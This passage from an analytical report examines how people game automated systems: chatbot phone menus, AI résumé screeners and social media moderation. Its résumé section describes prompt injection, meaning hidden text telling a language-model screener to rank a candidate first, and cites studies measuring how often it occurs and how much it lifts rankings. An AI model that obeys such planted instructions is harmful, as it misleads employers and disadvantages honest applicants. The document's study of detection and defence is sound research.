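Avoiding the chatbot can also make sense. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to wait for an agent and explain a problem, and the chatbot solves 40% of problems. Trying the chatbot first saves the caller an average of six minutes with the agent line, so it is worthwhile only if the chatbot takes less time than that. A caller who has already tried the chatbot for the same problem without success has even less reason to use it.

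Participants in the experiment waited seconds and were told the odds, which real callers have to guess. But the results suggest some remedies that don't involve blocking callers from reaching an agent. In a second experiment, more people chose the chatbot when they could see the average total wait for each route. When waits were short, it also helped if the chatbot said it couldn't solve a problem instead of giving a wrong answer. Kagan and colleagues suggest giving people a shorter wait for an agent after a chatbot fails.

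### How operators respond

Many operators make agents harder to reach. When McDougall called an airline, pressing zero and repeating "agent" didn't work, and he went through five or six submenus before reaching an agent. He calls these obstacles "speed bumps" and told CX Dive that they keep about 15% of incoming calls away from staff. That figure is one executive's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of those callers solved their problem another way.

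Speed bumps have the same drawback as the lender's higher bar. They also delay callers who really need a person, and some of those callers give up.

Operators can also replace the menu with a voice AI, which lets callers describe a problem in their own words. Better speech recognition should make mumbling less useful, but operators can still set the software to answer a request for a person with another question, even when it understands the request. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a pharmacy customer's complaint to New York City about having to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message.

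Callers have begun to automate their side too. Google's Pixel phones have been able to wait on hold for their owners since 2020, and Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone in 2025. Long holds deter fewer people who have these features. Meta's Muse assistant can also phone a shop to ask whether something is in stock, although TechSpot reports that some businesses hung up on it. In Meta's internal tests, handing calls to human contractors raised the success rate to 95–98%.

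### Why the containment rate misleads

According to McKinsey, many companies track only the containment rate of their menus, which is the share of calls that end without reaching a person, and don't measure whether callers are satisfied. Callers who give up count towards that rate too.

A hypothetical operator receives 1,000 calls a day, each from a different person, and its agents solve every problem that reaches them. It removes the option to press zero for an agent and adds two submenus, which solve nobody's problem but make another 100 people give up.

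| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Menu solves the problem | 450 | 450 |
| Caller gives up | 100 | 200 |
| Caller reaches an agent | 450 | 350 |
| Containment rate | 55% | 65% |
| Problems solved | 900 | 800 |

Containment has risen by ten points and the operator needs fewer agents, but 100 more people have gone without help. If the 200 who gave up all call again the next day and give up again, the operator has contained 850 of 1,200 calls, and its rate rises to 71%. If 50 of the 200 had instead learned on their first call to stay silent until an agent answered, containment would have fallen to 60%, even though the operator would have solved 50 more problems, for a total of 850.

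This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the operator games the measure. Containment can also rise for good reasons, and McKinsey says the financial institution's redesign raised both containment and satisfaction. To tell the two cases apart, an operator has to find out whether callers solved their problem, for instance by asking them or checking whether they soon call again about the same thing.

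The share of calls that stay with an automated assistant is easily confused with the assistant's accuracy. Riverside's figures show that about 75% of calls to Rivy stayed with the assistant and the rest went to a live operator. TechSpot reports that the figure came up when someone asked how accurate Rivy was. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because a caller can stay with the assistant and get a wrong answer, or hang up without an answer.

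### Laws that give callers a way out

California's AB 1609, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give customers access to a person from January 1, 2027. *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a simple way to ask for an agent during business hours, through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The business must then make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep her total wait under an hour.

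Customers can't sue under the law. Only public prosecutors can seek penalties, of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, and a company can show good faith by using "commercially reasonable" standards. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a communications workers' union sponsored the bill, and bankers and technology companies opposed it. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that software suppliers are building transfers to staff into their AI products. One of them, Zendesk, has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes.

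New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that covers old phone menus as well as AI. Brinsa explains that a business that gives callers no way to reach a person would have to show that it wasn't breaking the rule. The standard way would be a single step, such as pressing zero or saying "agent", that puts the caller in a queue and gives an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative such as a contact form or a callback.

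A US Senate bill from July 2025 would let callers ask for a US-based agent by pressing one button or speaking a command (TCPAWorld, *Who wants to talk to AI?*, 2025). The last action listed for the bill is its referral to a committee (wtfvote.us, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). In July 2026, Wilson reported that new EU rules would soon let shoppers ask for a person (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, 2026).

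Where such rules apply, the operator has to honour a caller's request for a person, made by pressing zero or saying "agent", so callers have less reason to mumble or pretend to be new customers. But California's 15 minutes start only when a customer asks for an agent, so they never start for someone who hangs up in the third submenu without asking. The operator can still count that call as contained.

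## How applicants feed résumé filters what they look for

Job applicants usually can't get round the software that reads applications first, the way a caller can try to get past a phone menu to a person, so many change the document they send. This began long before language models. HCM Technology Report, relaying the Washington Post, traces the trick of hiding keywords in white text back decades, to when job boards first became popular. Applicants have since added hidden instructions that tell an AI screener what to conclude.

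### How the software reads a résumé

Employers use applicant tracking systems mainly because they get too many applications. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto explains that if 500 people apply for a job and only a tenth of them are any good, the recruiter still has 50 good résumés and won't interview everyone. Dodds also cites a World Economic Forum figure that more than 90% of employers use some automated system to rank or filter applications.

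The system first turns the file into text. A PDF records which characters to draw, where to put them, and in what size and colour. A text-extraction program collects the characters and discards most of the other information. It therefore picks up white letters on a white background, which a recruiter looking at the page can't see.

The software then sorts the text into fields such as skills, experience and education. Modern systems often use keywords or fixed rules to compare these fields with the job's requirements as a preliminary filter (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*). Because keywords are only a proxy for skills, this filter can make mistakes. If an advertisement asks for SQL and budgeting, it can reject an applicant who "wrote database queries" and "managed the department's spending", and accept one who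 lists both keywords but has neither skill.

Newer systems also give a language model the résumé text and the job description, and have it score or rank the candidates. A language model can infer that someone who writes database queries probably knows SQL. Peditto thinks this helps applicants, because they no longer lose a job by choosing the wrong word. But the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé together, as text, and it may follow an instruction that the applicant put in the résumé. Text placed in a document to influence the model that reads it is called prompt injection.

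A career strategist Dodds interviewed said that many recruiters rely more on knockout questions, which applicants answer separately from their résumés. Hidden text can't change those answers, although applicants can still lie.

### From honest tailoring to hidden instructions

The mildest tactic is to describe real skills in the job advertisement's words. An applicant who replaces "wrote database queries" with "SQL" has changed only the system's input, so strictly speaking this is gaming. But it also makes the proxy more accurate, because the system now registers a skill she has. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), a guide for job seekers, recommends "optimizing to be understood" and warns against trying to outsmart the machine, which seems a sensible place to draw the line.

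Hidden keywords are harder to defend. They may be true, and some applicants probably hide a long list of skills only because it would look ugly on the page. But if they are false, hiding them keeps the lie from the only reader who might ask about it. Zhang and colleagues found that lists of skills were the most common kind of hidden keyword. They also found invented experience, certifications, and requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement.

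The most extreme tactic is to hide an instruction telling the model to praise the candidate or rank her first, which gives the model no information about her, true or false. One applicant wrote more than 120 lines of code to influence the AI and hid it in the file data of a headshot, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story.

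Zhang and colleagues count both hidden keywords and hidden instructions as prompt injection. This makes their headline figure easy to misread, because a hidden list of skills can get a résumé past a simple keyword search that uses no language model.

### How many résumés contain hidden text

The best evidence comes from the 196,682 résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined with hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Of these, 83,277 had passed through hireEZ's matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several companies' applicant tracking systems and covered July 2019 to December 2025.

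The researchers built two detectors. The first looks for text that is hard to see, such as tiny type or letters close to the background colour, and has a language model judge whether someone hid it on purpose. The second gives a model pictures of the pages and the extracted text, and asks it to find anything that appears only in the text.

To find out how often the detectors were right, the researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

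| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks they estimated that 86.1% of the résumés flagged by the first detector, and 92.7% of those flagged by the second, contained deliberately hidden text. The first detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text and leftovers from templates or file conversion. The second sometimes flagged visible text as missing from the page.

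The researchers used the first detector for the full count because running it on every résumé would cost about $20, compared with about $2,680 for the second. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. At a precision of 86.1%, around 1,750 of those would actually contain hidden text, or 0.9% of all the résumés. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if 2% of such résumés had it. So the share of résumés with hidden text could be slightly below 1% or a few times higher.

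In the longer dataset, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants then grew more cautious as employers learned of the tactic. Both explanations are guesses, but the early figures show that applicants were hiding text before screening by language models became common.

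In Duke University's press release on the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". Those dates match the hireEZ product data, but the rate in that data fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. The sevenfold rise is probably in the estimated monthly number of such résumés, which Zhang and colleagues calculated by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés hireEZ received.

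A count can rise this much while the rate falls if the total grows quickly enough. Suppose hireEZ received 10,000 résumés in the first month and 105,000 in the last. If 1.5% of the first month's résumés and 1.0% of the last month's had hidden text, the count would rise from 150 to 1,050, a sevenfold increase. Signing up more customers could bring in that many more résumés without any applicant becoming more likely to cheat. The larger count matters to the staff who handle these résumés, but it isn't evidence that the habit is spreading among applicants. Zhang and colleagues blur the difference between count and rate when they write in their abstract that prevalence has risen over the past one to two years.

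Most of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords or other professional content (90.5% in the hireEZ product data and 95.7% in the other set), though Kingery also describes the hidden text as "concealed instructions". That leaves about 140 résumés with instructions, or one in 1,400. Keywords may be more likely to work, since an instruction can get lost when the software sorts a résumé into fields, while a hidden skill ends up in the skills field. But instructions were more common in the more recent set, so their share may be growing.

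Hidden text appeared in résumés from every large industry, at broadly similar rates. People with a master's degree used it more than those with a bachelor's, and applicants for entry-level and executive jobs used it more than applicants for manager-level jobs. These differences are small, and some are based on only a few résumés.

### Why a survey finds forty times as many

Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of US job seekers admit to prompt injection. The figure comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release about a survey that included 1,200 US job seekers. Of those who hadn't used the tactic, 52% said they were considering it. The Star reports that Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained prompt injections.

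The gap arises partly because the survey counts people and the detectors count résumés. If every job seeker sends 40 applications and 41% of job seekers hide text in just one, about 1% of résumés contain hidden text. But people who believe in the trick would presumably use it more than once, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The wording of the survey question may explain much of the remaining gap between the two figures. Greenhouse describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but its release doesn't include the question itself. Someone who had added visible keywords, or had asked ChatGPT to get a résumé past the filter, might well have said yes. The release also doesn't explain how Greenhouse found its respondents. Detectors miss some hidden text, but they would have to miss nearly all of it for the two figures to agree.

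The same survey found that 22% of hiring managers had caught hidden prompts in résumés, which fits the lower figure quite well. At a rate of 1%, a manager who handles 300 résumés would receive about three with hidden text and might notice one or none.

ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, gives a figure in between. It finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star. Its head of data science told Dodds that the 10% applied to one new system and that the share across all résumés was probably in single digits. The company may count accidental hidden text that Zhang and colleagues would exclude, or it may attract different applicants. The best-supported estimate for the share of résumés with deliberately hidden text is 1%, since only Zhang and colleagues published how they checked theirs.

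### Whether hidden text works

Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether hidden text changed anyone's chances, because that could have harmed real applicants. Most of the evidence from real hiring is anecdotal. One graduate told the New York Times that about 60 applications with her normal résumé had led to one interview, while about 30 with hidden prompts led to six. A London consultant got five interviews within days of adding instructions to his résumé, though at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the instructions. As with the Edgenuity pupils, reporters mostly hear from people whose tricks worked.

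People in the industry are mostly sceptical. Fortune (2024) quotes ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer as saying that hidden keywords work but might account for only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. Peditto told Dodds he couldn't think of a legitimate tracking system that hidden prompts would fool. He thought an applicant would need to know the employer's criteria in detail to write an effective prompt, and could then just tailor her résumé to them. But recruiters and software firms have an interest in persuading applicants that the trick doesn't work.

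In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job and had a language model rank them. Then they added one sentence to a résumé, either praising the candidate or telling the model to rank the candidate above everyone else, and measured how many places the résumé rose. In one version of the test, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, five of them had ten years. The researchers ran each test 100 times, in random order, on two models.

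| Résumé with the added sentence | Model | Places gained with praise | Places gained with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

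Among ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places takes a résumé almost to the top. Baxi and colleagues conclude that when candidates differ in quality, the trick is weaker on average but "can occasionally" lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one. This understates the effect for one combination, in which the five less experienced candidates gained 6.5 places. Their average starting place can't be lower than eighth, so the gain puts them at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly all the more experienced candidates.

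The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, hardly any résumé moved up once about eight of the ten contained it. Some decline is unavoidable, because ten candidates share ten places and can't all rise. Testing one cheating candidate at a time is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many candidates cheat.

Applicants might keep using the trick even after it became common. Suppose a model always ranks résumés with the sentence above those without it. If one candidate in ten uses it, she gains 4.5 places on average. If eight use it, each gains only one place on average, but the other two drop to the bottom, an average of four places below where they would be if nobody used it. Either of them could move up by using it too. Baxi and colleagues measured only the candidates who used the sentence, so they can't show how much the others lost.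 But the arithmetic suggests that a useless trick can persist because a candidate who gives it up alone falls in the ranking.

The experiment was much simpler than real hiring. It covered one job, one measure of quality and two short sentences, with no keyword filter before the model and no recruiter after it. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026. The sizes of the gains therefore shouldn't be applied to current products. The finding most likely to last is that the trick works best when candidates are hard to tell apart, because a small boost is then enough to change their ranking.

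### When a language model writes the application

Many more applicants have a language model write their cover letters than use hidden text, so these letters may do more damage to hiring, even though they hide nothing and many employers wouldn't object to them.

Employers once learned something from a tailored letter because it took effort to write. Economists call this a costly signal: good candidates find it easier to produce, or have more reason to bother, so the letter helps to identify them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off coding jobs. Employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin told Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

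Galdin and Silbert studied proposals on Freelancer.com, using a language model to measure how closely each one fitted the job advertisement and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models became common, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish. Among proposals written with the AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. The site itself had therefore helped to make tailoring a less reliable signal for the employers who used it.

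To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before AI, but with proposals that gave employers no information. Without that information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price. These are simulated results, not observed changes in who gets hired.

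AI doesn't always make applications less informative, though. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, write the quality of a pitch as

s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε,

where a is effort, eₙ is expertise, e_g is how much AI improves this person's writing, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The employer sees only s and wants to know eₙ. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, and noise can more easily hide it. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 6, and the employer can tell them apart more easily than before.

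Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Evaluators guessed how experienced each writer was, and the researchers checked the guesses against the writers' real experience. ChatGPT access increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average. Evaluators also wanted more of the costlier evidence, such as background investigations. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than novices, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when they had used it. A plausible reason is that weak English had been hiding what the experts knew.

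When a language model screens applications, it may favor résumés it wrote. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. When the same models compared the two versions, most of them strongly preferred their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

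An applicant can gain this advantage without meaning to, by asking a popular chatbot to improve her prose. But she usually can't know which model the employer uses, and some models in the study showed no consistent preference for their own text over another model's. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Xu and colleagues also reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who or what had written a résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

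### How people present themselves to an AI

Applicants also change how they describe themselves when they believe that an AI will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly online. In a typical study, people imagined applying to a college or for a job. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess them and the other half that a person would. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

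In one of the studies, a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 on average, on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. So people adjust their answers for any assessor, but more for a machine. To illustrate the possible effect on hiring, the researchers imagined an employer that accepts only people who score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a person did. That share depends on the cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

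The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would determine whether they could join a paid research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher. A trial on Upwork, another site for freelancers, suggested the same effect, but the researchers couldn't assign those applicants at random.

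These people were acting on a folk theory that AI values analysis over feeling. When the researchers asked participants to think of reasons why this might be wrong, the difference between the AI and human groups disappeared. The theory may well be wrong for a particular system, in which case applicants distort their answers and gain nothing, much like the Kenyan participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Laws that require employers to disclose their use of AI, such as New York City's Local Law 144, may therefore change how applicants answer.

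### How employers respond, and who gets caught

Employers can make hidden text useless without accusing anyone. Dartmouth recommends stripping a file's formatting when it arrives. Many tracking systems show recruiters all the text in the same visible form, and ManpowerGroup says it extracts only the parts of a résumé it considers important. hireEZ has built both detectors from Zhang and colleagues into its products. General-purpose prompt-injection detectors do badly here because they look for instructions. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, one detector found 7, another found 5, and a third found 87 but also flagged almost every honest résumé.

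Some recruiters reject anyone whose résumé contains hidden text. A recruiter for the software company Commercetools told the New York Times that she does so almost every week, because she wants honest candidates. If an employer rejected every résumé flagged by the detector Zhang and colleagues used for their count, about one rejection in seven would be a mistake. Judging by the hand-checked sample, rejecting only résumés that both detectors flag would avoid nearly all these mistakes but miss over a quarter of the real cases.

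Even a correct detection doesn't prove that the applicant hid the text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. ManpowerGroup's head of data science told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services could also be adding it, since recruiters earn money from successful applications. Zhang and colleagues judged intent from the text alone, and a list of skills looks the same whether the applicant or a template's designer hid it. Their count therefore includes an unknown number of people who did nothing wrong. A British recruiter who found a hidden instruction phoned the candidate about it, which gives an innocent applicant a chance to explain.

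Detecting AI-written prose is less reliable than detecting hidden text. Dartmouth warns that AI-prose detectors make many errors, especially with people who aren't native English speakers. These errors are particularly unfortunate if Cowgill and colleagues are right that evaluators learned more about ability from AI-assisted letters specifically when applicants came from non-English-speaking countries.

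Many employers are turning to evidence that is harder to fake. In Greenhouse's survey, 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. Interviews take time and money on both sides, so they burden honest applicants too, as stricter lending requirements burden honest borrowers. An employer that only wants to defeat hidden text can do so more cheaply by ignoring it and judging what is visible on the page. Applicants then gain nothing by hiding text, and someone who downloaded a template containing it keeps her chance at the job.

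## How people reword posts to avoid automated moderation

People reword social media posts so that other people understand the message but automated moderation misses it. This is the opposite of hiding keywords in a résumé, which an applicant does for the software in the hope that the recruiter won't notice. The rewording is usually called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak", and it covers altered spellings, euphemisms and symbols.

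### How automated moderation works

A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so software checks them first. The simplest check compares the words in a post with a list. This is fast and cheap, but it ignores context, so it can flag a lesson about harassment as harassment. A classifier, which is a program trained on posts that people have labelled, estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. It can take the surrounding words into account, but it may still rely heavily on single words that were common in the rule-breaking posts. Both methods use wording as a proxy for what the operator cares about, such as whether a post encourages self-harm.

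The operator then decides what to do with the result. To use invented thresholds, it might remove a post that the classifier rates at least 95% likely to break a rule, send one rated between 70% and 95% to a human reviewer, and show one rated between 50% and 70% to fewer people. YouTube and Facebook also have policies for "borderline content", which comes close to breaking their rules but doesn't. *The need for greater transparency* notes that YouTube's definition gives limited information about how to recognise such content. A platform can also block searches for a word, which leaves up the posts that contain it but makes them harder to find.

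Posters will probably notice if a post disappears, but reduced visibility, which users call shadowbanning, is much harder to detect. A creator whose videos usually get between 500 and 5,000 views can't tell whether one with 600 was held back or just interested fewer people. The poster may also see no sign of the restriction. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that TikTok had restricted certain hashtags while giving people who used them the impression that their posts were as searchable as anyone else's, according to The Advocate. Tracking Exposed, a project that studied TikTok's keyword bans in several countries, calls shadowbanning hard to trace and not well researched.

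Someone who respells a word on TikTok gets less clear feedback than the pupils on Edgenuity, who saw a mark within a second of trying a trick. The TikTok user sees only a view count, which would have varied anyway, so it's hard to tell whether the respelling made a difference. False beliefs about which words trigger moderation can therefore last a long time.

### What algospeak looks like

Many rewordings just change the spelling, such as "ghey" for "gay". Others replace a word with one that sounds similar, or with a picture of something whose name does. Some describe the thing indirectly. In a 2024 interview with Yates, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the linguistic anthropologist Calhoun said that creators who thought it risky to mention race called a white person a "blank google doc" or "8.5×11", the size in inches of American printer paper.

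New terms can also arise by accident. Some creators wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video popularized the mistake, and other lesbian users began to use the term to describe themselves.

In Chinese, creators can replace a character with Latin letters that hint at its pronunciation. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) quotes one caption in which the letter L replaced the second character of the word for "elf" (jīnglíng). Chinese online reviewers have also used a phrase that literally means "newspaper eat" to say food isn't tasty.

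Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out Her Nip Nops*, call the practice linguistic self-censorship. They found it was most common with words about race, gender and sex. But it had also spread to videos that were unlikely to be moderated, where creators used it to be funny or to show which side they were on. Counting altered words therefore overstates how often people are trying to get past a filter.

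### Readable to people but not to software

A disguise is useful only if readers can see through it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the writer's problem as choosing the amount of alteration, d, that gives the largest value of

U(d) × (1 − D(d)),

where U is the share of readers who still understand the post and D is the chance that the software detects it. Both fall as the writer alters more of the text.

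The table applies this to a sex education teacher whose lawful videos a platform often blocks by mistake. The numbers are invented. The last column shows the average number of people who see and understand a video that would have reached 100 people without moderation.

| Wording | Readers who understand | Chance of detection | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| New code word | 30% | 10% | 27 |
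| Same code word, now popular | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| Same code word, now on the platform's list | 90% | 60% | 36 |

At first the teacher would do better with the plain word, because the code word helps only once many people know it. By then the platform's staff have probably seen it too. After they add it to their list, it works slightly worse than the word it replaced, and someone has to invent another.

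Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off by altering 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, producing 700 items. Seven language models judged whether the items contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words. The models generally still caught familiar respellings. They had more trouble detecting misinformation written with unfamiliar code words, but they also often couldn't work out what those words meant. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how much human readers would understand. A group that shares slang and context can probably follow much more than a model that sees one sentence.

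The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle faces this trade-off in 32 languages. One of its managers said that TikTok sometimes flags its news videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language or group.

There is some direct evidence that code words stop working over time. Before interviewing TikTok creators in 2022, Steen, Yurechko and Klug searched the app for 70 known examples of algospeak. Three of the terms returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. Yet "unalive", a substitute for "kill", was still in use on TikTok in 2024 and had spread to other sites. TikTok's staff must know such a famous word, so either the company saw no need to block it or its software didn't penalise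 "kill" much in the first place.

### Who rewords posts, and how often

Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 creators who had used algospeak. According to Zhao's summary of the study, the creators mainly wanted to reach their audience and to evade moderation that they saw as inconsistent and biased. One who taught people about sexual assault said TikTok had taken down a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Another thought algospeak was "90 percent effective", but had no way to know what would have happened to the same videos in plain language. The researchers recruited them by searching for algospeak and messaging 198 creators who had used it, so the interviews are evidence of motives but not of how common the practice is.

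A later survey supports the creators' account. In *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a researcher who blogs as mxeddie reports that people mostly disguise words when they post content they believe TikTok moderates. For some groups, particularly Black users, disguising words was also a chance to be creative with language.

The best-known estimate of how many people do this comes from a poll of 1,000 Americans in August 2022. Almost a third of those on social media and gaming sites said they had used emojis or other phrases to get around banned terms, according to Forbes's *From Camping To Cheese Pizza, 'Algospeak' Is Taking Over Social Media* (2022). TELUS International, which commissioned the poll, sells moderation services and benefits if the problem looks large. Someone who had once disguised a swear word in a game could truthfully have said yes. Forbes also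 reports that more than half of Americans had seen an increase in algospeak at times of political or cultural tension, but TELUS International's press release (2022) makes the much weaker claim that 51% had seen algospeak.

Zhao measured what creators actually wrote in Chinese "movie recap" videos, in which a narrator retells a film's plot. He searched YouTube and found 96 channels with at least 1,000 of these videos each. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they were usually much more popular. Movie recaps are useful for studying rewording because they contain a lot of text, crime and violence. The narrator also usually says the original word aloud while the caption shows the altered one.

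Software extracted the captions from 200,913 videos posted before 2025. A version of GPT-4o then picked out terms in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, and guessed the original words. Zhao checked the guesses by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms. He left out emojis, euphemisms and skipped words because they are harder to detect reliably, so his figures are a lower bound.

About 80% of the channels altered some words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. The table shows how often creators altered the words on his list, for some of his 15 topics.

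| Topic | Times altered | Times left plain | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered these words about 90,000 times and left them plain about 3.2 million times, so even words that someone had chosen to disguise appeared plain 97% of the time. Many channels alter words, but they usually do so infrequently, and a minority of creators does much of it. Thirty percent of the channels altered these words more than 10% of the time.

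Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and regulators have fined many online merchants for making them. Some creators disguise "first" and "most" even when retelling a film's plot, which isn't an advertisement. They seem to have learned of this rule and applied it far too widely.

Videos that contained a paid advertisement provide some evidence that creators understand that rule. After allowing for differences between channels, Zhao found that the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in these videos than in those without an advertisement, although he had expected creators to be more careful when they had more to lose. But creators altered superlatives more in videos with advertisements than in others they posted on the same day (3.0% against 2.2%), and words about the police less (1.3% against 3.3%). They may have taken more care where the law actually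 applied. The evidence is weak because only 498 videos had such advertisements, and Zhao couldn't explain why creators altered words on the other topics less.

Hardly any of the altered terms were about politics. Zhao suspects that creators avoid the most dangerous subjects altogether because altering the words might not protect them. A count of altered words doesn't include what people decided not to post.

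### Whether platforms really penalise the words people avoid

Creators have to guess which words are risky. In the journal *American Speech*, *Among the New Words* describes people avoiding words they assume the platform has banned, and words with similar meanings, "just in case". Calhoun told Yates that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation.

The companies say there is little to avoid. A YouTube spokesperson said the site "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", according to *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC article republished by The Star in Kenya. Meta and TikTok also told the BBC that the idea is a myth. Even if YouTube has no such list, a classifier can still give a post a higher risk score because of one word in it.

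TikTok's denials deserve particular caution because investigators have caught it restricting ordinary words. In 2019, Reuter and Köver reported for the German site Netzpolitik that TikTok's moderation rules let it limit the spread of protest videos. In 2020, TikTok admitted to restricting hashtags such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" (Dawson, 2020, *TikTok admits to censoring LGBTQ+ hashtags*).

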